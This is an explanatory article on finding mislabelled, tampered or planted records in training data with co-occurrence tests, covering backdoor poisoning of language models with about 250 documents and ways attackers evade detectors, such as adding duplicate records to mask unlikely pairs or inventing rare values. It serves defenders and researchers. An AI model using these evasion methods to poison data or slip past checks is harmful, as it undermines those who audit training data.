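# Detecting corrupted or injected records in AI training data by co-occurrence statistics, and how attackers evade the tests

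## What the tests look for and how they are scored

A co-occurrence test compares how often two values appear together in a dataset with how often they would appear together if they were unrelated. Analysts can run such tests on training data, the examples a machine-learning model learns from, to look for records that are mislabelled or that someone has tampered with or planted. The tests need only one pass over the data to get all the counts, and nobody has to train a model or read the examples.

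The method needs records with categorical fields. A record is one training example, arranged as a row of fields, and a field is categorical if its values are names from a list, such as countries or class labels. Databases and spreadsheets mostly have this form already. An analyst can convert text to this form by noting which words each document contains.

But an attacker can do the same counting, so a test's value against deliberate corruption depends on both how many bad records it catches and how much corruption an attacker who knows the test can still get past it.

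### A small table and what can go wrong in it

Suppose a retailer collects product reviews to train a model that separates genuine reviews from spam. Here are six invented records:

| Record | Country | Category | Source | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norway | Skis | App | Genuine | Nothing |
| 2 | Kenya | Coffee | Web form | Genuine | Nothing |
| 3 | Norway | Coffee | App | Spam | Nothing |
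| 4 | Norway | Skis | Web form | Spam | A customer wrote it; the label is a slip |
| 5 | Kenya | Skis | Web form | Genuine | The country was Norway until somebody changed it |
| 6 | Kenya | Coffee | Partner feed | Genuine | An outsider wrote it and slipped it in |

Record 4 is a mislabelled record, meaning that its label is wrong, whether by accident (as here) or on purpose. Record 5 has an altered field, the country. Record 6 is an injected record, meaning that an attacker added it to the data. Either of the last two is also a poisoned record if the change or addition was meant to alter what the trained model does. Real datasets don't include motives, so a test that counts values can't distinguish deliberate corruption from accidental errors.

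Only record 5 looks unusual, because few Kenyans review skis. Record 4 has the same values as many real spam records, and record 6 is, if anything, more typical than the genuine records around it.

Accidental errors can be much more common than the word "slip" suggests. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, describe a defect in DetectRL, a public benchmark from 2024 for programs that tell human writing from machine writing. In one of its prepared evaluation sets, 336 of 1,008 records labelled human contain machine text. In the corresponding training set, 10,847 of 32,574 records carry the wrong label. Both figures come to about 33.3%, which is not what tired annotators would produce, and Shill and Nandi conclude that the error arose when the benchmark's makers built those sets from the raw corpus. (An earlier passage of their paper gives the error the opposite direction,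 human text labelled as machine. The appendix, which has the counts, is the more specific account.)

They confirmed the defect by matching the affected records to the source corpus and measuring how many three-character sequences the texts shared. They did not use a co-occurrence test, and one probably would not have helped. A test for rare combinations works poorly when a third of the records are wrong, because that many bad records shift the counts used to judge them, an effect called masking. The source corpus worked because it was separate from the damaged sets. It served as a clean reference, a trusted sample to compare suspect data against, but not every dataset has one.

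### From counts to scores

Say the retailer now has 10,000 reviews, of which 1,000 come from Kenya and 2,000 concern skis. A contingency table gives the count for every combination of values:

| | Skis | Other products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |
| Elsewhere | 1,992 | 7,008 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The totals along the edges give each field's marginal distribution: how often each value occurs, ignoring the other field. If country and category were unrelated, skis would make up a fifth of the Kenyan reviews, as they do of all reviews. So the expected count for Kenya and skis is

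E = (row total × column total) / n = (1,000 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 200.

The table has 8 records containing both values, but 200 would be expected if the values were independent. Dividing 8 by 200 gives the observed-to-expected ratio, 0.04. In terms of probabilities, the ratio is P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)), here 0.0008 / (0.1 × 0.2). A ratio of 1 means that the two values occur together exactly as often as unrelated values would.

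The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Robert Fano defined it in 1961 under a slightly different name, and *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied it to pairs of words. With logarithms to base 2, a pair that occurs twice as often as expected scores +1 and a pair that occurs half as often scores −1. PMI contains the same information as the ratio but puts excess and shortfall on the same scale.

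Both measures describe a single cell. Pearson's chi-squared statistic pools all the cells of the table:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the observed count in a cell and E the expected one. For the reviews the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Cell | Observed | Expected | Ratio | PMI (base 2) | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, skis | 8 | 200 | 0.04 | −4.64 | 184.32 |
| Kenya, other | 992 | 800 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 46.08 |
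| Elsewhere, skis | 1,992 | 1,800 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 20.48 |
| Elsewhere, other | 7,008 | 7,200 | 0.97 | −0.04 | 5.12 |

The last column adds up to a statistic of 256, so country and category are related beyond reasonable doubt. If they were unrelated, the statistic for a two-by-two table would exceed 3.84 by chance only one time in twenty, and 10.83 only one time in a thousand. These thresholds depend on the degrees of freedom, which are (r − 1)(c − 1) for a table with r rows and c columns, or 1 here.

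The same arithmetic works for values that occur together too often. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews are labelled spam, and 40 reviews arrive through the partner feed, 38 of them labelled spam. If feed and label were independent, about 4 of those 40 would be labelled spam. The ratio of observed to expected is 9.5, and a model trained on these records may well learn to treat the partner feed as a sign of spam. Tests on text look for the same kind of excess between words and labels, and some express it as a z-score.

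The ratio for a value and a label is the label's share among records with that value divided by the label's share overall, so it can never exceed 1/P(label). That maximum is 10 for spam, which makes up 10% of the data, and 1.11 for genuine, which makes up 90%. The low maximum for genuine makes the ratio less useful against an attacker who wants the model to mistake advertising for honest opinion. The attacker would plant records labeled genuine, and even if every partner-feed record had that label, the ratio would be only 1.11.

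Small counts cause problems for both high and low ratios. A source that occurs once in the whole dataset, in a record labelled spam, has a ratio of 10, the same as a source with 40 spam records out of 40, although the 40 records are stronger evidence. Low ratios are limited by support, which is the number of records that contain a value or combination. If two values each have a support of 50 among 10,000 records, their expected count together is 0.25. Any record that combines them brings the observed count to at least 1 and the ratio to at least 4, so a test for unlikely pairs cannot flag it, however absurd the combination. Chi-squared is also unreliable when expected counts are small, and the usual rule of thumb is that they should be 5 or more in all or most cells.

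Large counts are misleading too, because chi-squared grows with the number of records even when the relation between the fields stays the same. Multiplying every cell in the ski table by 100 leaves the ratio for Kenya and skis at 0.04 but raises chi-squared from 256 to 25,600. In a dataset of a million records, a relation between two fields that is too weak to matter can still exceed any conventional threshold.

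### Odd records, odd fields, odd datasets

The cell-level ratio is the natural tool for checking whether a particular record is odd. The retailer looks up the ratio for each pair of values in the record and flags the record if the lowest ratio falls below some threshold. This would flag all eight Kenyan ski reviews, including Record 5, but it would also flag genuine ski reviews by Kenyan customers.

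Chi-squared and mutual information measure whether a pair of fields, taken as a whole, is odd. Mutual information is the average PMI over all records. For the ski table it is about 0.029 bits, which is a weak relation despite the very large chi-squared value. Untampered data should also show a relation between country and category. Independence is a convenient baseline, but it describes real data poorly, so a large chi-squared value is not a sign of tampering unless the analyst has some reason to expect a smaller one.

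The tests can also score a whole dataset or a new batch of it. Suppose 1,000 new reviews arrive and 130 are labeled spam, compared with 1,000 of the 10,000 older reviews that the retailer trusts. Chi-squared for old against new is about 8.9, a value that chance would exceed less than 1% of the time, so the batch deserves a look. But the test doesn't identify which reviews to remove. About 30 of the 130 are surplus, and these counts can't distinguish them from the ordinary spam. A batch can be badly skewed even if every record in it combines ordinary values.

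Much confusion about what frequency tests can do comes from conflating these levels. A test that reliably flags a contaminated batch may be useless for finding the records to remove.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

When a test flags individual records, three numbers measure how well it works. Recall is the share of bad records that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of good records that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are bad, and it depends on the other two numbers and on how common bad records are in the data.

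In a dataset of 1,000,000 records with 250 bad ones, a test with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 225 of the bad records and about 9,998 of the good ones. Precision is 225 out of roughly 10,223, or 2.2%, so a person who checks the flagged records by hand will look at about 45 for each bad one found. At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,400 for 50% precision, and to about 1 in 40,000 for 90%.

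Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20, about two thirds of its alarms are real at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% are real at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector of the time could reach the lower rate while still catching a useful share of the intrusions, and he expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them.

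False flags matter less in data cleaning in one respect, because the retailer can delete a flagged training record without investigating it. Deleting some 10,000 records to remove 225 bad ones loses about 1% of the data, which may be acceptable. But the false flags are not random. A test for unlikely pairs will always flag the Kenyan skiers first, and a model trained on the remaining records will learn less about unusual but genuine cases.

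### Why 250

The figure of 250 bad records comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work, with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an impractical amount of text for an attacker to supply, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

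The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, with some extra runs on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text for each run. The documents were meant to create a crude backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. At a rise of 50, the output was already visibly broken.

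The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. Their share was about twenty times as large for the smallest model, but this made little difference to the backdoor's effect.

The results were similar when the team fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). With GPT-3.5-turbo and a backdoor that switched the language of the answer to German, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed is therefore not always 250, and it also depends on the training settings. In the 1,000-example set, lowering the learning rate (how far each example shifts the model) raised it from 20 poisoned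 examples to 90.

The result may not apply in other settings. The backdoors were simple, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the full safety training given to a commercial model, but its more limited corrective training suggests that they are fragile. A hundred corrective examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in a smaller open model. The pretraining data was also running text rather than rows of categorical fields, and the poisoned documents were not filtered before training.

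If an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of records, bad records become rarer as the dataset grows, and the test's precision falls. With the same 250 records among 100 million, the same test yields 225 true flags and about a million false ones, a precision of 0.02%. Removing the flagged records would still help the defender, because 90% recall leaves only 25 poisoned records in the data, and even 100 were too few in these experiments. To have 250 left after such a filter, the attacker would have to insert 2,500.

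### What the attacker knows and controls

That calculation uses a fixed recall of 90%, but recall against an attacker depends on which records the attacker sends.

Some attackers know nothing about any test. Souly and colleagues study an attacker of this kind, who can rewrite a fixed number of examples at will. The model must behave normally without the trigger, but nothing checks the data. Their poisoned documents all paired one phrase with random text. A defender who counted what follows that phrase would find random text far more often than expected, but would first have to know which of millions of phrases to count.

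Knowing the type of test helps an attacker even without access to the defender's counts. An attacker who knows that the retailer drops unlikely pairs can stick to likely ones, and can guess without any data that Kenyans seldom review skis. An attacker who has the exact test, its threshold and the data can calculate the score of every planned record in advance and discard those that would fail. This is plausible because many training sets are public and anyone can tabulate them. An attacker who knows the test and chooses records to pass it is called an adaptive attacker.

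Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. Moving last helps the defender only if the attacker can't fully predict the inspection, so a retailer who runs the same published test on every batch gives up most of the advantage.

An attacker's knowledge is of little use without control over the right part of the record. A dishonest annotator may be able to change only labels. In a table of country against label, each change moves a record from one column to another and leaves the country totals unchanged. Someone who can edit other fields, such as country, can move records between rows. Someone who can only add records cannot lower any existing count, but each addition raises a row total, a column total and n, which changes the expected counts that the test relies on.

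The remaining limit is the number of records an attacker can insert, which depends on their access to the data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of one widely used training corpus. That is more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up for their largest model. Anthropic argues that getting material into the corpus was always the harder part, and that an attacker sure of placing one web page could make the page longer. That would not work in a table of categorical records, because each row has a fixed set of fields. Each further repetition of a pattern takes another row, which adds one to a cell count that somebody may be checking.

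## The ratio test for unlikely pairs of values in shipping records

*Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets* (Das and Schneider, 2007) describes an early test of this kind, which came out of an effort to catch smugglers. The test flags a record when two of its values occur together much less often than expected. *Detecting Patterns of Anomalies* (Das, 2009), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the test and its experiments in more detail.

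The data came from PIERS, a reporting service for goods passing through ports, and each record describes one container entering the United States. Some of the ten fields have few values (22 countries, 16 US ports, 4 shipping lines), while others have thousands (4,218 shippers, 6,412 importers). The researchers sorted the numeric fields (size, weight and value) into five levels each to make every field categorical. The data included no known cases of smuggling, so the researchers had to plant the odd records.

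### Rare values and odd combinations

A common way to find odd records is to fit a model of normal data and flag the records it assigns the lowest probability. For categorical fields, the usual model is a Bayesian network. It computes a record's probability by multiplying together the probability of each field's value given the values of a few related fields.

The trouble comes from fields like shipper. If a shipper occurs only once in the data, its factor is tiny, and the whole product shrinks with it, however ordinary the rest of the record may be. A list of the least likely containers therefore fills up with small firms. Das puts the share of records with a one-off shipper at more than 20%. (That is hard to square with 4,218 shippers, since a fifth of the 90,000 records used for training would need 18,000 of them. The figure may be a share of the shippers.)

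In an invented example of how the ratio helps, a large shipper occurs in 800 of N = 10,000 records and a certain country in 500, but the two never occur together. A small shipper occurs once, with that same country. Das estimates each probability as (count + 1) / (N + 2), so that an unseen combination still gets a probability above zero.

| Pair | Records with the shipper | Records with the country | Records with both | P(a,b) | P(a,b) / P(b) | P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) |
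|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shipper, country | 800 | 500 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| Small shipper, country | 1 | 500 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 20 |

By joint probability, the two pairs are about equally suspicious. They still look alike after dividing by the country's probability, which corrects for rare countries but not for rare shippers. Only dividing by both the country's and the shipper's probabilities separates them. If shipper and country were unrelated, the large shipper would have had about 40 containers from that country, so having none is informative. The small shipper has sent only one container, so its country of origin means very little.

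The last column is again the observed-to-expected ratio, which Das calls r. People who search shopping-basket data for goods that sell together call the same quantity "lift" or "interest", but they look for high values.

A second weakness of Bayesian networks is that the programs that learn the dependencies between fields only approximate the best answer. If a program misses a dependency during training, it stays missing for every record tested afterwards. The ratio test avoids this problem because it doesn't use a learned structure and is calculated from the counts each time.

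### The steps of the test

The full test also compares combinations of fields. It runs as follows:

1. Form every set of up to k fields. The shipping experiments used k = 3, so {shipper, weight} can serve as one combined field and {country, commodity} as another.
2. Take each pair of sets A and B that have no field in common, and keep the pair only if its mutual information is at least 0.1, a threshold that Das chose by trial. Unrelated fields seldom give low ratios, so computing them is mostly wasted effort. The user can also drop pairs such as city and country, where one value fixes the other.
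3. For the record under test, look up how often its values a (for the fields in A) and b (for the fields in B) occur in the training data, separately and together. Then compute r = P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) from the estimates above.
4. Flag the record if any r is at or below a threshold α. The experiments varied α between 0.001 and 0.02. The record's score is its lowest r.
5. Optionally, combine the evidence. Sort the low ratios from smallest to largest, start with the smallest, and multiply it by each later one that shares no field with those already used.

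Multiplying ratios of 0.01 and 0.02 on separate fields gives 0.0002. This product equals the ratio for the merged field sets only if the first pair of sets is independent of the second. Das concedes that this independence doesn't hold in general, but offers the multiplication as a reasonable heuristic.

Step 2 can remove a pair of fields that contains an unlikely pair of values. The Kenyan ski reviews had a ratio of only 0.04, but the mutual information of country and category is about 0.029 bits, which is below the threshold, so the test would have dropped those fields before computing the ratio. Mutual information is an average over all records, and a gap in one small cell hardly changes it.

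Checking single fields against each other is fast. With 500,000 training records, Das needed about 17 seconds to test 10,000 containers at k = 1, 133 at k = 2 and 790 at k = 3. The Bayesian network took under 5 seconds. On a dataset with 41 fields, the time rose from 15 seconds at k = 1 to about two hours at k = 2.

### Results on planted errors and network attacks

For the main experiment, Das used 90,000 shipping records as training data and 10,000 as a test set. He altered 1,000 of the test records by redrawing the values of up to l fields in each at random from the fields' marginal distributions. The new values are individually as common as any others but unrelated to the rest of the record. He repeated this for 20 test sets.

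The two baselines were the Bayesian network and LERAD, a program that learns rules of the form "shipments by this firm come from that country" and scores records by the rules they break. Das and Schneider's second test, the marginal test, flags rare values and rare combinations. It measures rarity by the share of records whose value is at least as rare. If a fifth of all records have one-off shippers, a one-off shipper scores 0.2 and passes.

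With one altered field per record, the ratio test did best and the marginal test came second, both well ahead of the baselines. Both still beat the baselines when up to three or seven fields were altered. Das plots these results as precision-recall curves and does not state the values in the text.

The experiment suits the ratio test rather well, because redrawing a value at random breaks the relation between fields but keeps each field's frequencies roughly the same. A tenth of the test records were bad, so flagging records at random would have had a precision of 10%. Some "altered" records were probably unchanged, because a random draw from four shipping lines will often return the original one.

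In another version, Das replaced 1,000 test records from June 2002 with records from June 2003, leaving out any with values that the training data lacked. The marginal test now did best, the ratio test came second, and both baselines did very poorly. This result is useful for detecting change, but it is a warning for data cleaning, because presumably nearly all the 2003 records were genuine shipments. Trade had changed in a year, and tests based on past combinations will flag genuine records when that happens.

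The other dataset, KDD Cup 99, holds connection records from a simulated military network, with labelled attacks. The ratio test found almost all apache2 attacks at very high precision, but only with step 5; without it, the Bayesian network did better. The ratio test did slightly better on two other attack types and clearly worse on password guessing. The marginal test failed altogether because, with 41 fields, even a normal connection usually contains some combination absent from the training data. Das also cites harsh criticism of how the simulators produced this dataset, so the results may not apply to real network traffic.

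### Values too rare to flag

The division that protects small shippers from false flags also protects anyone who uses rare values. Let C stand for a count in the training data. With the estimates above, the ratio is

r = (C(a,b) + 1)(N + 2) / ((C(a) + 1)(C(b) + 1)).

To see how low r can go, suppose that the values never occur together, so that C(a,b) + 1 equals 1. No value can occur in more than N records, so (N + 2) / (C(b) + 1) is always greater than 1. Therefore r is always greater than 1 / (C(a) + 1), and it can fall to α or below only if

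C(a) > 1/α − 1.

The same holds for C(b). With α = 0.05 both values must occur more than 19 times, and with α = 0.02 more than 49 times. Das uses this result to save memory by having the program group all rarer values of a field together and skip them. The average shipper in the experiment had about 21 records (90,000 divided by 4,218), so at α = 0.02 the program must have skipped most shippers.

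This minimum is necessary but far from sufficient. The numbers from here to the end of the next part are calculated from the formula and do not come from the thesis. With N = 10,000 and α = 0.05 again, two values that occur 800 and 500 times but never together give r = 10,002 / (801 × 501), or about 0.025, so the test flags them. If the first value occurs only 10 times, r is 10,002 / (11 × 501), or about 1.8. The test cannot flag any pair containing that value, however common the second value is, because r cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

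A pair can be flagged only if (C(a) + 1)(C(b) + 1) is at least (N + 2)/α, which is 200,040 here. Two equally common values must each occur at least 447 times, in about 4.5% of all records. A value that occurs 20 times passes the minimum, but it can be flagged only when paired with a value that occurs at least 9,525 times.

With more data, the test can cover values that make up a smaller share of the records. In a dataset of a million records, two equally common values need about 4,472 occurrences each, or 0.45% of the total, before the test can flag a record that pairs them. But a record containing a value that has never occurred before passes at any dataset size. A record that pairs a new shipper with the country with 500 records has a ratio of about 20, so an attacker who can make up a shipper name can evade this test. The marginal test catches such records only in fields where new or rare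 names are unusual, and shipper is not one of those fields.

### Masking by repetition

So far, the counts have come from data that excludes the record under test. Das keeps the two separate in his experiments. People who clean a training set often have only one dataset, so the counts include the bad records too.

The thesis allows for some bad records in the training data, on the grounds that they do little harm if most records are normal. That is reasonable for the data as a whole, but not for a single cell of the table. Suppose that somebody adds m identical records to the 10,000, each combining the value that occurs 800 times with the one that occurs 500 times. Every addition raises both totals, N and the joint count by one:

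r = (m + 1)(10,002 + m) / ((801 + m)(501 + m)).

| Identical records added (m) | r | Flagged at α = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.0497 | Yes, just |
| 2 | 0.074 | No |
| 20 | 0.49 | No |

Two records are enough because they triple the numerator while making up only 0.02% of the data, so their effect on the totals is negligible. Leaving each record out of the counts while scoring it, a common precaution, raises the number needed to three.

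Raising the threshold α doesn't help much. To flag the 20 copies, α would have to be about 0.5, and the test would then also flag the many pairs of common values in real data that occur half as often as expected.

The number of copies an attacker needs is roughly α times the expected count, here 0.05 × 40 = 2, so it grows with the dataset. In a million records with the same proportions, the expected count is 4,000 and the attacker needs 201 copies to pass the test. This hinders an attacker who wants to insert only a handful of records, but not one who needs a few hundred anyway. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with 250 documents. If a similar number worked for categorical records, and all of them shared the same unlikely pair, every one would pass.

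The copies need to match only on the two values being tested, and the effect can be accidental. If an import script writes the wrong country into 300 records from the same shipper, the repetition masks the errors in the same way.

### Searching for groups of odd records

The ratio test scores each record alone, but a smuggler probably sends more than one container. Das, Schneider and Neill (2008), in *Anomaly Pattern Detection in Categorical Datasets*, therefore added a second stage that considers records together. They assume an adversary who makes records look as random as possible but has access to only one port or shipping line, for example. The adversary's records then share that port or shipping line even though their odd values differ.

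The method first scores all records with a single-record test, either the ratio test or a Bayesian network. It scores the training records too, leaving each one out of the counts when scoring it. It then sets the threshold so that a fixed share of the training records, usually 10%, counts as odd. Since the training data supposedly contains no bad records, that share is the false positive rate.

For every value and every pair of values, such as "country is Japan and shipper is ShipCo", the program then compares the share of matching records flagged as odd in the test data with the share in the training data. Suppose 200 containers in the test data came through one port and a smuggler altered 20 of them. The first stage flags about 18 of the 180 unaltered containers and, at best, all 20 altered ones. That makes about 38 flags, when we would expect 20 from the rate in the training data.

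Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an excess this large arising by chance, which here is well under one in a thousand. With thousands of comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so the last step controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of chance findings among the groups reported. Das and colleagues set the limit at 0.9, which is extremely lax, because they wanted to compare methods over a wide range of recall. They advise users to choose their own limit.

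The researchers altered 100 of 10,000 shipping test records by changing one field in 10% of each randomly chosen group of at least 200 records. The group search had significantly higher precision than the ratio test alone, and the improvement was larger when they altered 20% of each group. An older method, WSARE, did no better than random flagging, with a precision of about 1%. WSARE compares how many records match a rule now and in the past, and altering existing records leaves most of those counts nearly unchanged.

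On KDD Cup 99 they cut the attacks to 1% of the test records and measured the area under the precision-recall curve between 10% and 90% recall, which amounts to the average precision over that range:

| Attack type | Ratio test alone | With group search |
|---|---|---|
| neptune | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| apache2 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| snmpguess | 0.962 | 0.977 |
| guess password | 0.732 | 0.779 |
| smurf | 0.676 | 0.766 |
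| mailbomb | 0.178 | 0.224 |

Results vary much more between attacks than between methods. The group search can add little where the single-record test already works, and it mostly fails on mailbomb, where the single-record test also fails.

A third experiment used simulated anthrax cases among hospital emergency records. The ratio test assigned no score to about half of the anthrax cases, so no threshold could bring its recall above 0.5. The group search raised precision at recall levels below 0.5 but could not recover the unscored cases.

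Das and colleagues also checked whether the program named the right groups. They compared the records in the reported groups with those in the groups where they had planted errors, dividing the number of records in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.27, compared with 0.15 for naming the entire test set. A customs officer would get a better list of containers to open than before, but only a rough idea of which port or firm to investigate.

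The second stage helps against masking only when the attacker spreads the oddness over many different pairs. No pair then repeats often enough to be hidden, and the records still produce too many flags at one port. The second stage does not help when the data that supplies the counts contains repeated copies of the bad records, because the first stage no longer flags those records and the second stage can only count flags. Das states the assumption that most bad records must stand out on their own. The method is also supposed to tolerate a small percentage of bad records in the training data, but the two copies in the example were a very small percentage. If the counts come from separate, clean data, the copies cannot shift them, but then the clean data prevents the masking and the group search adds only precision.

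### Slightly odd records and later methods

McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, retested the group search on shipping data, with the Bayesian network as its first stage. They planted sets of records, making each set by copying one genuine record and redrawing the same one or two fields at random in each copy. Their own method, FGSS, scores how surprising each field value is. It then searches for groups of similar records that share an excess of mildly surprising values, so no single record has to look odd as a whole.

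With ten groups of ten records among 10,000 and one altered field, the area under the precision-recall curve was 6.8% for the Bayesian network alone, 16.2% for the 2008 group search and 54.3% for the better version of FGSS. Again, telling contaminated datasets from clean ones was much easier than finding the bad records. The 2008 method scored 94.1% at the easier task, though on a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50%.

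FGSS seems suited to finding repeated copies because it searches for repetition, but McFowland and colleagues did not test it with the copies in the training data. They fitted their model to 100,000 separate records without planted groups, and they assume that training data in general has either no such groups or only a very small proportion of bad records.

More recent work changes how the thresholds are set. Costa and Papatsouma (2024), in *A novel framework for quantifying nominal outlyingness*, give each combination of values its own minimum support, the lowest count that would be unsurprising given the probabilities of its values. A record's score is the sum, over its combinations that fall at or below their minimum, of

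minimum support / (actual support × lengthʳ),

where length is the number of values in the combination and r is now an exponent chosen by the user (not the ratio). Short combinations weigh more because they ought to be common. Users can supply the probabilities themselves. If a disease is known to affect 5% of patients, the program need not flag patients merely for having it. In simulations with the true probabilities, no record with a known-rare value stood out, while two older methods, which can't take such information, kept flagging them.

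Results on four public datasets were mixed. The method ranked the outliers higher than both older methods on breast cancer data, and lower on solar flares and thyroid cancer. The support problem also remains. To avoid calling nearly everything rare, the program stops at the combination length where some minimum would drop below 2. In three of the four datasets, with between 148 and 683 records, that length was 1, so the program never compared two values.

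If the probabilities come from outside the data, an attacker cannot change that half of the comparison by adding records. But the actual support still comes from the data, so an attacker can raise it above its minimum by adding enough copies of a record.

Statisticians can sometimes prove that masking fails. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) gives such a result for a method that computes its estimates from a subset of h of the n records. If there are q outliers and an attacker replaces g of the other records, any outlier with a score above a certain bound remains an outlier, provided that g + q is less than n − h. The ratio test has no comparable guarantee, because it counts every record. The result covers numbers and categories with a natural order, such as small, medium and large, but shippers and countries have no such order.

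*From Zero to Hero* (2026) takes another recent approach with OUTFORMER, a pretrained model that finds outliers in a table without being trained on it. The model turns each categorical value into a yes-or-no column, which preserves rare values and unusual combinations, and its developers report that it transfers reasonably well to tables made up mostly of categories. They call this a preliminary study and say they did not design the model for fields with very many values. The shipper field alone would need 4,218 columns. The outliers in their tests also came from a different class and made up 15 to 20% of the data, whereas 250 planted records in a million make up 0.025%.

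## Dependencies between columns as error detectors

Most of the tests so far estimate what a normal record looks like from the data itself, which leaves them open to masking. Database engineers often start instead from a rule relating two fields (columns of the table) and look for records that break it.

### Rules with and without exceptions

The classic rule is a functional dependency, such as postcode → city, which requires any two records with the same postcode to have the same city. If one record pairs postcode 0150 with Oslo and another pairs it with Bergen, at least one is wrong. The rule alone can't identify which, because it doesn't specify the correct city for each postcode.

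Real data seldom obeys such rules perfectly. An approximate functional dependency holds for most records, and the exceptions are the suspects.

A statistical constraint is weaker still, requiring only that two fields be related or unrelated, possibly within each value of a third field. Statisticians had long used such constraints when *Detecting Data Errors with Statistical Constraints* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied them to data cleaning. The requirement that two fields be unrelated is the real addition, because a functional dependency cannot express it.

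That requirement can expose errors even when every record is plausible on its own. In an example from Yan and colleagues, somebody has filled in "white" for every Toyota Prius whose colour was missing. A white Prius is ordinary, but a car's model and colour should be unrelated, and now the model predicts the colour.

### From a broken constraint to the records behind it

Yan and colleagues' system, CODED, takes a dataset and a list of constraints from the user. For categorical fields, it computes chi-squared. A high value violates a constraint that the fields be unrelated, and a low value violates a constraint that they be related. (The paper's printed formula for expected counts leaves out the division by the number of records.) When a constraint is violated, the user knows that something is wrong with two fields, but not which records to fix.

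CODED then looks for the k records (the user chooses k) whose removal would lower the statistic most, or raise it most if the fields should be related. It can't feasibly try every combination, since 10,000 records contain about 2.7 × 10³³ different sets of ten, so it removes one record at a time, always the one whose removal helps most. When the fields should be unrelated, the researchers preferred to work backwards, discarding the records whose removal makes the violation worse until only k are left. This suits errors that belong together, like the white Priuses.

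The paper illustrates the counting with this table:

| | BMW X1 | Toyota Prius |
|---|---|---|
| White | 192 | 200 |
| Black | 213 | 189 |
| Blue | 54 | 369 |

Chi-squared is about 173, far above the 5% significance threshold of 5.99 for a table of this shape. The most unusual cell is blue BMWs, with 54 records where about 160 would be expected. But CODED does not flag those records, because removing one would raise the statistic by about 1.7. It instead suspects records in cells with more records than expected, since removing a black BMW lowers the statistic by 0.62 and removing a blue Prius lowers it by 0.59. The ratio test for shipping records flags only records in cells with fewer than expected.

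CODED chooses a cell and then takes one of its records at random, so it cannot single out the wrong records within a cell. If 30 of the 213 black BMWs were wrong, about 14% of the black BMWs it returned would be wrong.

### How well CODED did

The main test on categorical data used the Car Evaluation dataset from UC Irvine's public repository. The researchers required buying price to be related to a car's overall rating, and safety level to be unrelated to the number of doors. They then overwrote values in a field with the field's mean, at an error rate they call moderate (20 to 45%), but they don't explain what the mean of a categorical field is.

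They measured success by the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. CODED averaged 0.45, and DBoost, a program that uses correlations in the data to find outliers, averaged 0.24. A third method uses denial constraints, which are logical rules such as "a more expensive car must have a higher rating". It failed here because every rule the researchers could construct had too many exceptions among genuine records.

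Two of the other datasets contained real errors, though their fields were numeric, so CODED used a rank correlation in place of chi-squared.

| Data | Constraint | Measure | CODED | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Price and rating related; safety and doors unrelated | Average F-score | 0.45 | DBoost 0.24 |
| Temperature sensors | Readings of two neighbouring sensors related | Average precision | 0.93 | Denial constraints 0.65, DBoost 0.47 |
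| Ice hockey players | Games played unrelated to an earlier performance score, within each draft year | Precision among 50 records | 0.68 | DBoost 0.28 |

The hockey result is the most persuasive. The researchers had believed this public dataset was free of errors until it violated their constraint. The provider had filled in missing values with zeros or averages.

A test on 100,000 hospital records compared CODED with a method based on approximate functional dependencies, using two column pairs, postcode with city and postcode with state. Both methods had perfect precision and equal recall for the first 3,000 records returned. After that, CODED kept improving while the other method got worse, because it could find a wrong city or state but not a wrong postcode.

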